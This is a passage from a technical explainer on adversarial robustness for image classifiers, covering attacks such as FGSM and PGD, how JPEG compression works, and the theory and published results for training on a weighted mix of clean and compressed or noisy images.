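# Training image classifiers on a weighted mixture of clean and compressed images for adversarial robustness

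## Adversarial perturbations, JPEG compression and the idea of a combined loss

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "stop sign". Changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can often make the network return a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example, and they have proposed many defences.

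One of these defences changes how the network is trained. For every training image, the developer makes a copy and compresses it, adds noise to it, or does both. The copy keeps the original's label. The clean loss is the network's error on the original image, and the transformed loss is its error on the copy. Training minimises the combined loss, which is a weighted sum of the two. The clean loss has weight ξ, called the clean weight, and the transformed loss has weight 1 − ξ.

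Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, proposed a version with JPEG compression. They compressed each training image, added Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) and gave the clean loss nine tenths of the total weight. This raises the question of whether a little training on compressed copies makes a classifier harder to fool and, if so, how much is best. Such training may not help against attacks, because a JPEG encoder discards detail without regard to the network, whereas an attacker looks for the change that harms that network most.

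### Loss, gradient and regulariser

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. L(θ, x, y) denotes the loss for a network with weights (adjustable parameters) θ on an image x with correct label y. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training moves all the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats this with the next batch of images.

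A regulariser is an addition to training that discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in its training set. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is a standard example. Zhang and Gao describe compression as a regulariser because the transformed loss penalises weights that give the right answer on an image and the wrong one on its degraded copy. They also used fine-tuning, continuing the training of an already trained network instead of starting from random weights.

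### How an attacker computes a perturbation

The attacker also uses the gradient of the loss, but keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker then changes the pixel values to increase the loss.

The perturbation size, ε, limits how far an attacker can change each colour value. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different one. Digital images typically store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range. An ε of 2/255 allows a change of up to two levels, and 8/255 allows up to eight. Zhang and Gao write 2/255 as 2 in one place and as 0.008 in another.

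A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can rank perturbations differently. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker shifts every value by 2/255, the L-infinity size is under 0.01 while the L2 size is about 3. If the attacker changes a single value from 0 to 1, both sizes are 1. A network that withstands perturbations under one norm may therefore fail under the other.

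Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function keeps only its sign for each pixel value. Every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack requires one gradient computation.

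Their explanation of why so small a step does so much damage bears on the combined loss. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker raises every positively weighted input by ε and lowers every negatively weighted input by ε, the sum increases by εmn. Although ε may be a single brightness level, n is in the hundreds of thousands, so the total change can be large. Most random noise of the same size cancels out, because it raises the sum about as often as it lowers it.

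Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Without any defence, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss on fresh FGSM examples, an early form of adversarial training, reduced the error to 17.9%. They called this mixture "an effective regularizer". Zhang and Gao's combined loss has the same form, but uses a compressed and noisy copy instead of the adversarial one. The digit experiment is a poor guide to photographs, because its ε was a quarter of the whole brightness range and the test used the same one-step attack as the training, but it gives no evidence that noise alone is an effective defence.

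FGSM has an obvious limitation. The gradient describes the loss near the original image, and the loss surface may bend before the step is over. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), give it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection: whenever a step carries the image outside the permitted set, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Under an L-infinity limit this amounts to clipping each value so that it stays within ε of where it began. FGSM is the case of one step with α equal to ε. Zhang and Gao also test with I-FGSM, an iterated FGSM that clips after each step and differs little from PGD.

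Two other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, are common in the compression literature, and both measure the size of a perturbation by its L2 norm. DeepFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat, computes the shortest step across it, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the margin by which the network scores the correct label above the others. Both attacks produce fainter perturbations than FGSM, and compression removes faint perturbations most easily.

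### What the attacker knows

All these formulas require gradients of the network. An attacker can compute them in the white-box setting, which assumes full knowledge of the classifier. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks this knowledge and usually computes the perturbation on a substitute network, hoping it will also fool the target. Perturbations computed on one network often do fool another, a property researchers call transferability.

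The gray-box setting lies between them. In Zhang and Gao's paper, a gray-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights but does not know that there is a defence. Zhang and Gao computed the gray-box perturbations on the network with its original weights, before any fine-tuning on compressed images. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in the same sense. A gray-box attacker may therefore know everything about the original network but compute the attack on a different system from the one being tested.

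The attack setting can change a result more than the defence does. Zhang and Gao's undefended 50-layer ResNet correctly classified 65.4% of unperturbed test images (its clean accuracy) on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM at 2/255 cut this to 17.5% when they computed the perturbation on the same network, but only to 45.0% when they computed it on a related 101-layer network. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack, the perturbation size and what the attacker knows. The most demanding case is an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the specific defence being tested.

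### What JPEG throws away

JPEG is the usual format for photographs, and in its common form it is lossy, meaning the decoded image differs from the original. CCITT (1992), the international telecommunications standards committee, set out the central steps in Recommendation T.81, which an encoder and decoder typically carry out as follows.

1. The encoder converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour channels at lower resolution, because human eyes resolve colour poorly. The standard leaves the choice of colour space to the application. Zhang and Gao skip the conversion in their modified version.
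2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that the range centres on zero.
3. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each block. The transform rewrites the 64 values as 64 coefficients, each of which gives the amount of one fixed wave pattern in the block, from a flat patch through broad ripples to fine texture.
4. It divides each coefficient by a quantisation step, which it takes from a table with one entry per coefficient.
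5. It rounds each quotient to the nearest integer. The integers then go into the file through a further stage of packing that loses nothing.
6. The decoder multiplies each integer by its quantisation step, inverts the transform, adds 128 and clips the results to the range from 0 to 255.

For pixel values s(i, j), the transform in the third step is

S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j) cos((2i + 1)uπ/16) cos((2j + 1)vπ/16)

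with i and j running from 0 to 7, C(0) = 1/√2 and C = 1 otherwise. In exact arithmetic one can undo it perfectly. Dividing by the quantisation step is harmless too, since multiplication reverses it. The information goes in the rounding, and some goes earlier if the encoder has reduced the resolution of the colour channels. Typical tables have larger steps for the fine patterns, whose coefficients tend to be small, so many of those coefficients round to zero and vanish from the picture.

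Users control the compression through the quality factor, a setting from 1 to 100 that scales the quantization table. Lower values give larger steps and a coarser image. The standard prescribes no default table, so the same quality factor can compress an image differently in different programs.

JPEG compression rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of a quantisation step, which erases an adversarial perturbation in some coefficients and enlarges it in others. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 35 becomes 32. If an attacker adds 3 to it, the result is still 32, so the perturbation disappears. A coefficient of 39 also becomes 32, but if the attacker adds 3, it becomes 48, so a change of 3 grows to a change of 16. The larger the perturbation relative to the step, the more coefficients cross a rounding boundary.

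### From cleaning the input to retraining the network

Compression was first used in this field to clean images that an attacker might have altered. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, July 2016) applied several ordinary transformations to adversarial images and counted how many stopped fooling the network. Changing brightness or contrast had little effect. Blur, noise and JPEG encoding could neutralise 80 to 90% of the images from iterative attacks. Surprisingly, images from the cruder one-step attack were the most likely to keep fooling the network.

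Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, examined the one-step case a month later. They attacked ImageNet validation images with FGSM, using an OverFeat network pretrained on ImageNet, and compressed the results at quality 75. They recorded the probability that the network gave to the label it had ranked first on the untouched image. This probability averaged about 0.6 before the attack, fell below 0.15 after a perturbation of 1/255, and rose to just over 0.4 after compression. At 5/255 and 10/255 it fell further, and compression hardly raised it. Accuracy also recovered substantially at 1/255, though not to its clean level. At the larger sizes it recovered too little to be of practical use. They judged JPEG "far from a solution", since even their largest perturbations were barely visible.

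Dziugaite and colleagues suggested that natural photographs, most of which have been through JPEG at some point, occupy a small region of the space of all possible images. On this view, a perturbation pushes an image out of that region and recompression pulls it back. To test whether any disturbance of similar size would work, they took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels, and added them to the image instead of compressing it. The images stayed adversarial, so the benefit at 1/255 depends on the structure of what JPEG removes, although they said they did not know why it works.

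Using heavier compression to counter stronger perturbations lowers accuracy on clean images, while light compression often leaves the perturbation in place. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this a major limitation of the whole approach. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, encountered the problem on small photographs and traffic signs. As they lowered the quality factor, attacks succeeded less often at first and then more often again. They suspected JPEG's blocky artefacts, which were absent from the network's training images, so they retrained the network on compressed images, a step they named vaccination. Zhang and Gao's combined loss builds on this but includes the original image as well as the compressed copy.

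Retraining a network on compressed images is separate from cleaning its inputs. Compression at test time changes the image that reaches the network, whereas compression at training time changes only the weights and leaves any perturbation in an incoming image intact. Das and colleagues do both in each of their papers because a network trained on compressed images tolerates heavier compression at test time, which removes more of the perturbation. Zhang and Gao likewise compress incoming images, then pool the outputs of several fine-tuned networks.

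High robust accuracy in such a system does not show how much the combined loss contributed. An experimenter would have to test both the original and the retrained network on attacked images, with and without compression, and compute the attack separately for each network. If the retrained network did better only when the images were compressed first, then retraining would merely have recovered the accuracy lost to compression, which is why Das and colleagues first used it.

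## How to write the combined loss and what it penalises

For an image x with label y, Zhang and Gao minimise

J′ = ξ L(x) + (1 − ξ) L(x_q)

where L(x) is short for L(θ, x, y) and x_q is the compressed and noisy copy at quality factor q. At ξ = 1 the copy drops out and training is ordinary. At ξ = 0 the network trains on copies alone, as in the vaccination of Das and colleagues.

Rearranging the terms brings out the regulariser:

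J′ = L(x) + (1 − ξ) [L(x_q) − L(x)]

The bracket is the extra loss on the copy. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the copy. The two losses are 0.11 and 0.51, the bracket is 0.41, and at ξ = 0.9 the regulariser adds 0.04 to the clean loss. Unlike weight decay, this regulariser can be negative, which happens when the network does better on the copy than on the original. The regulariser would also shrink if the network got worse on originals while its loss on copies stayed the same, but the full loss would rise as long as ξ is above zero, because L(x) has a net weight of ξ.

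Another common convention keeps the clean loss at full weight and multiplies the transformed loss by a factor α, giving L(x) + α L(x_q). Dividing J′ by ξ shows that α = (1 − ξ)/ξ, or ξ = 1/(1 + α). Clean weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 therefore correspond to α ≈ 0.11, 1 and 9. The same parameters minimise both versions, but the gradient of J′ is ξ times that of the α version. Switching from J′ to the α version therefore requires multiplying the learning rate by ξ to keep plain gradient descent steps the same.

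### Drawing the copy at random

Computing both losses for every image takes two passes through the network. Training can instead use one pass per image by picking the original with probability ξ or the copy with probability 1 − ξ, and computing only that loss. If G is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the network's weights and G_q is that of the transformed loss, the expected gradient is ξG + (1 − ξ)G_q, which is the gradient of J′.

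Drawing at random adds variance of ξ(1 − ξ)‖G − G_q‖² per image, where the double bars denote L2 length. The factor ξ(1 − ξ) is 0.25 at ξ = 0.5 and 0.09 at ξ = 0.9. But random drawing also lets the developer process twice as many images with the same computation, so it gives the steadier gradient whenever the added variance is smaller than the variance of the combined gradient from one image to the next. This is likely at ξ = 0.9 with mild compression, since the copy looks much like the original and the two gradients should be close.

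The schemes give the same average gradient at given weights, but the trained networks may still differ. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using the current batch's statistics, receives a different mixture of images under each scheme. The variance of the gradients also affects optimisers such as Adam, which scale each step using a running average of squared gradients.

### Comparing the copy with the network's own output

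The transformed loss compares the output on the copy with the label. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, compared it with the network's output on the original instead. They wanted stable outputs under everyday distortions such as compression, resizing and cropping, and did not design the method against attackers. Their objective is

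L(x) + α D(f(x), f(x′))

where f is the network's output, x′ is a copy with Gaussian noise, and D measures how far apart the two outputs are. The second term is a consistency loss. For classification they use

D = −Σⱼ P(j | x) log P(j | x′)

where P(j | x) is the probability that the network gives to class j on image x.

Zheng and colleagues call this formula the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, but as written it is the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the output on the original, which is a measure of how spread out that output is. If the network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 on both images, the KL divergence is 0 and the formula gives 0.33. Minimising the formula therefore also pushes the network towards confident outputs on originals, unless the developer treats the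 original's output as a constant when computing the gradient. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for two outputs p and p′ with equal weights is

H(½p + ½p′) − ½H(p) − ½H(p′)

where H is the entropy. It is zero only when the outputs agree, has an upper bound, and treats the two outputs symmetrically.

A consistency loss penalises a change in the prediction in either direction, while the combined loss penalises only a change for the worse. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the original image. If that probability is 0.5 on the compressed copy, the bracket L(x_q) − L(x) is 0.18 and the KL divergence is 0.02. If it is 0.7, the bracket is −0.15, so the combined loss falls, while the KL divergence is again 0.02.

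The two losses also differ on images that the network gets wrong. If its predictions for both images are identical and give the correct label a probability of 0.1, the consistency loss is zero and only the clean loss corrects the error. The transformed loss is 2.3 and also pushes the prediction for the copy towards the correct label. This helps as long as the label can still be recovered from the copy. When compression has destroyed the detail that separates two similar breeds of dog, the network can reduce the transformed loss only by guessing or by memorising the training image. A consistency loss allows the prediction for the copy to stay uncertain, although the gradient may then also lower the network's confidence on the original.

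A developer can compute a consistency loss on unlabelled images. It cannot be the only training loss, because a network that returns the same output for every image minimises it.

Zheng and colleagues left the label out of the second term because training on noisy copies with the ordinary objective made their network underfit even the original task. Its score on an image-ranking task fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 5,065 with 0.2, for pixel values between 0 and 1. These results are evidence against heavy noise at the weight they used, on a task other than classification, but they are only weak evidence about light noise with a clean weight of 0.9.

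The consistency loss requires the model's outputs for both the clean and compressed images, so randomly drawing one of the two does not avoid the second forward pass. To limit the extra computation, Zheng and colleagues first trained on the original objective, then added the consistency loss during fine-tuning, when they updated only the final fully connected layers.

No fixed rule converts the α of a consistency loss into ξ. The closest counterpart to α is the factor 1 − ξ in front of the bracket, since both multiply a quantity that is zero when the compressed copy and the original are identical. But the two quantities have different scales (0.18 and 0.02 in the example), and their ratio changes from image to image.

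### What noise penalises

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there, shows what the regulariser discourages. Let δ = x_q − x be the difference between copy and original. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and H the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixel values. Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

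Take a copy with noise and no compression. Each entry of δ is an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². Averaged over many draws, g·δ is zero. In the last term the products of different entries also average to zero, and each squared entry averages σ². What remains is

expected J′ ≈ L(x) + (1 − ξ)(σ²/2) tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Noise training therefore penalises upward curvature of the loss around each training image. The slope g, which an attacker follows, has dropped out.

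It comes back when one looks at where the curvature originates. The classical analysis is by Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. For a squared-error loss, he split the curvature term into two parts. One contains the squared first derivatives of the outputs, and the other contains their second derivatives multiplied by the error in the output. The part with second derivatives can be negative without limit, which makes the whole expression unsuitable as a penalty to minimise directly. Bishop showed that this part vanishes to leading order at the minimum, where each output equals the average target for its input. The penalty that remains is

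(σ²/2) Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²

where yₖ is the k-th output and xᵢ the i-th input. Penalties on the squared derivatives of a fitted function are called Tikhonov regularisers. The derivation assumes small noise, a very large data set, and a network flexible enough to reach the best possible fit. Under those conditions, a developer could skip the noise and minimise the penalty itself.

For cross-entropy with separate yes-or-no outputs, Bishop obtained the same sum with each squared derivative divided by yₖ(1 − yₖ), which is no longer of the standard Tikhonov form. The division has a consequence that is easy to miss. Such an output is usually a logistic function of a score a, and its derivative is then y(1 − y) times the derivative of the score. The penalty for one output becomes

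(σ²/2) y(1 − y) Σᵢ (∂a/∂xᵢ)²

The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99, so the penalty almost disappears on images that the network already classifies with confidence, even if the score changes steeply with the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the penalty in adversarial training of logistic regression can also disappear once predictions become confident enough.

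For small noise, a consistency loss based on the KL divergence gives the same penalty as Bishop's analysis of cross-entropy. When two outputs are close, the KL divergence between them grows with the square of their difference, and averaging that square over the noise produces the same expression. For small Gaussian noise, using the label or the network's own output as the target therefore matters less than it first seems, at least near Bishop's ideal optimum. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) extends this kind of analysis to deep networks with noise at every layer. It writes the average penalty in terms of each layer's Jacobian (the derivatives of the final layer with respect to that layer) and the Hessian of the loss with respect to the final layer.

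### What compression penalises

Compression behaves differently because its error is the same every time the image comes round. Write e for the compressed image minus the original. At a given quality factor, e has no randomness to average away, so its first-order term survives:

expected J′ ≈ L(x) + (1 − ξ) [g·e + ½ eᵀHe + (σ²/2) tr(H)]

Where rounding has set a coefficient to zero, e contains that piece of detail with its sign reversed. The term g·e is then positive if removing the detail raises the loss, which means the network was relying on it for the right answer, and training reduces that reliance. If removing the detail lowers the loss, the term is negative and training reinforces the effect. Here too, a KL consistency loss has no first-order term, and it penalises the square of the change along e in either direction.

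Any part of the gradient g at right angles to the compression error e contributes nothing to g·e. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 independent directions, and compressing it at one quality factor tests only one of them. A second quality factor adds at most one more. Compression errors differ between images, so over a whole training set the penalty covers the kinds of detail that JPEG tends to discard. An attacker's perturbation can instead lie mostly in coarser patterns that JPEG keeps, and the compressed copies do little to train the network against it.

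The expansion is reliable only for small changes to the image. Under heavy compression, the higher-order terms can matter, and then only the bracket L(x_q) − L(x) describes the penalty accurately.

### Random noise against a worst-case step

The gap between a random disturbance and a chosen one can be calculated for a photograph. On the same 224 by 224 colour image, an FGSM step with ε = 2/255 has an L2 length of ε√150,528, or about 3.04. Gaussian noise with σ = 2/255 has almost exactly the same length, because the mean of so many squared random values is very close to σ². Zhang and Gao do not state their σ, so it is assumed here to equal ε to make the comparison even.

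To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an FGSM step of size ε, no term in this dot product is negative, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. For independent, zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the L2 norm. When ε = σ, the FGSM increase is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ times the standard deviation of the change from noise.

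This ratio is at most √150,528, or about 388, which it reaches when all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about 310, which is √(2/π) times the maximum. It would be much smaller only if a few pixels accounted for most of the gradient.

Suppose FGSM raises the loss by 2, enough to cut the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.12. At a ratio of 310, noise of the same length typically shifts the loss up or down by 0.006, leaving the probability between about 0.89 and 0.91. For a one-standard-deviation change in loss from noise to match the attack, σ would have to be 620 brightness levels, but the range is only 255.

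Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved the general version of the attacker's half of this calculation. An L-infinity attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, and an L2 attack raises it by ε times the L2 norm. They also analysed training on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss on an adversarial copy. For small ε, the mixture equals the clean loss plus half of the attack's first-order damage. By the same reasoning, a combined loss with an adversarial copy and clean weight ξ equals

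L(x) + (1 − ξ) ε‖g‖₁

At ξ = 0.9 and ε = 2/255, the coefficient of ‖g‖₁ is 0.0008. If the second copy instead has random noise of the same length (σ = 2/255), the penalty is (1 − ξ)(σ²/2) tr(H), and the coefficient of the trace is 0.000003. These coefficients don't show the relative strength of the two penalties, because the norm and the trace are different quantities. But the adversarial penalty acts on ‖g‖₁, the quantity that FGSM exploits, and shrinks in proportion to ε, while the noise penalty acts on curvature and shrinks in proportion to σ².

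The distance to a wrong label follows the same pattern as the loss. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest perturbation that changes the label with the size of the noise needed in a random direction. For linear classifiers and those with nearly flat class boundaries, the noise must be about √d times as large, where d is the number of input values. Their experiments on several deep networks agreed closely with the theory.

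They also considered an attacker who can search only within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. The smallest successful perturbation is then longer by a factor of about √(d/m), which is only 10 when m is 1% of d. If training made a linear classifier completely insensitive to a randomly chosen half of all directions, an attacker would need a perturbation only 1.4 times as long. The directions that compression affects are not random, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much a partial defence could achieve.

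Noise training still helps somewhat against an attacker, to the extent that it reduces the network's derivatives in every direction and so shrinks the gradient that FGSM and PGD use. Halving every entry of g would halve the first-order damage, but there is little reason to expect a reduction that large when the noise is no larger than the attack and gets a tenth of the total weight. Goodfellow and colleagues called zero-mean noise "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples" for the same reason. They described adversarial training as a search among the possible noisy inputs for the ones hardest to classify.

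Any reduction must also carry over to new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found very different gradient norms on training and test images, and suggested that the gradient properties a network learns in training do not generalise well. A network may therefore be less stable than a small penalty on the training set suggests.

### The case for a link between noise and attacks

Zhang and Gao chose Gaussian noise partly because of *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which reaches a more hopeful conclusion from much the same geometry. The paper argues that errors on noisy images and errors on adversarial images come from the same weakness. If so, a method that reduces one kind of error should also reduce the other.

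Their model treats the region of wrong answers near an image as everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong at noise level σ. The L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and is negative for μ below one half. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. The formula contains no image size, but the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 values each, noise at σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54. A network that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred at that distance has an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

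Ford and colleagues then tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. Training with noise of σ up to 0.4 and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerated noise more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance less. They concluded that training on Gaussian noise "moderately improves adversarial robustness".

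A theorem on Gaussian distributions supports the link without assuming a flat boundary. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ < 1/2 of noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest misclassified input is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary gives the largest median distance. The theorem covers attacks that start from noisy images, but defenders usually want to protect clean ones.

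For clean images, the flat-boundary model is an approximation that can be far off for individual images. On a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at a chosen class found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Ford and colleagues also report an exception on MNIST, where an adversarially trained network withstood small perturbations but was less accurate than an ordinary network in noise at σ = 0.3 (78.2% against 96.9%).

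The formula also shows why low noise levels help so little. At a given σ, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the nearest error only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. Even a network that failed on one noisy copy in a billion would have an error at about 6σ. With σ = 2/255, that distance is 0.047, while an FGSM step of 2/255 on a 224 by 224 image has a length of 3.04. At σ = 0.4, the level Ford and colleagues used, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at 0.93, still much less than the length of that step.

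Such low error rates are also hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. Ford and colleagues calculated that even with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away. Both lines of argument therefore indicate that noise training moves the boundary in the right direction, but much too little when the noise is about the size of the attack.

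The argument gives no comparable distance for compression, because the formula relies on noise that is equally strong in all directions, while a JPEG error has one direction per image and quality factor. On ImageNet images compressed with JPEG at five levels of severity, noise training raised average accuracy from 56.2% to 63.6%, so a penalty on sensitivity in all directions includes some protection against compression. But one noise-trained network's accuracy on very noisy images fell from 57% to 10% when those images were saved as JPEG files, a change that human observers could hardly see. Robustness to noise therefore does not guarantee robustness to noise followed by compression, and a developer who combines them has to choose their order as well as the strength of each.

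## How to choose the compression and the noise

The developer must choose the compression strength, quantisation steps and amount of noise for the transformed copies. The right choice depends on whether the finished classifier will compress incoming images. If it will, the copies should prepare the network for the artefacts this compression produces. Otherwise, they can help only by making the network less sensitive to the detail that compression discards. Almost all the published evidence comes from systems that compress at test time.

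### Training on compressed images alone

In the study that introduced vaccination, Das and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs rescaled to 48 by 48 pixels. Clean accuracy was 82.9% and 97.8%, respectively. They then retrained at nine quality factors, from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10. Each run started from the previous run's weights because they reasoned that a slightly lower quality would shift the class boundaries only slightly. They trained on compressed images alone, so ξ was 0.

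The retrained networks specialized in the compression quality they were trained on. On CIFAR-10 images at quality 20, the quality-20 network was the most accurate of the nine and the quality-100 network was the least accurate. At quality 100, their ranks were reversed.

To test robustness, Das and colleagues computed perturbations on the original network. Each of the nine retrained networks then classified each image at nine quality factors, which gave 81 votes per image.

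| Images | Original network | 81-vote ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at ε = 0.02 | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs, no attack | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM at ε = 0.08 | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

These gains combine the effects of retraining, compression at test time and voting. The perturbations also targeted a network that was not in the ensemble. The perturbations transferred to the retrained networks, but less to those trained on heavier compression. Those networks may have been more stable, or they may just have become less similar to the attacked network.

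In *SHIELD*, Das and colleagues repeated the procedure on ImageNet, retraining a 50-layer ResNet at eight quality factors from 20 to 90, again with ξ = 0. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.005 and a decay of 94% over 250,000 iterations. Each network again did best at its own quality factor. When test images were compressed for both the original and retrained networks, retraining raised accuracy under strong perturbations by more than 7 percentage points. Of the results in the two studies, this comes closest to isolating the effect of vaccination, though the perturbations again targeted the original network.

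The *SHIELD* results also suggest that closely spaced quality factors add little. Eight networks, each voting once at its own quality, classified 59.9% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 4/255. Letting each network vote at all eight qualities raised this to 60.1%. The final system had four networks, for qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, and compressed each 8 by 8 block at a quality drawn at random from those four. It reached 59.3% on the FGSM images and 72.1% on clean images, compared with 73.5% on clean images for the eight-vote version.

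### Which quality factor

Das and colleagues also measured the original ResNet's accuracy on compressed images before any retraining. The table gives the results in per cent, with ε = 4/255 for both FGSM attacks.

| JPEG quality | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 75.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| 90 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| 70 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 59.5 | 48.0 |
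| 50 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 30 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 62.5 | 53.5 |
| 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |

Mild compression works best against the faint Carlini-Wagner perturbations, and heavier compression only lowers accuracy. Accuracy against FGSM keeps rising as the quality factor is lowered to 20, but at that setting the network loses 8 points of accuracy on unattacked images, so retraining can help most at low quality factors.

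The best setting also depends on what the attacker knows. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared eight JPEG qualities on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and chose 25 as the best compromise. When the attacker also computed gradients through the compression step, no quality gave a successful defence. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the best two settings, 15 and 25, left a ResNet with about 20% accuracy.

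Heavy compression in training also tends to lower accuracy on uncompressed test images. In *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured JPEG augmentation as a baseline for their own method. They trained two networks on each of four fine-grained data sets (birds, dogs, flowers and pets) and compressed every training image at a quality drawn at random from one of three ranges. Clean accuracy fell in 16 of 24 comparisons, and the changes ran from −3.1 to +1.2 points. The average drop was 1.1 points for qualities from 1 to 50, 0.4 for 50 to 100, and 0.3 for the full range. A combined loss with a high clean weight should reduce clean accuracy less, since the network still trains mainly on originals.

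A developer who compresses images at test time should compress the training copies at the quality factors the system will use, and a few well-separated values are probably enough. Without compression at test time, qualities above 50 have less of a downside, but these experiments do not show that they improve robustness.

### A quantisation table built around the perturbation

Standard JPEG tables preserve the detail that people notice. Zhang and Gao instead designed a table that preserves the detail that networks use and discards the frequencies in which perturbations are relatively strong.

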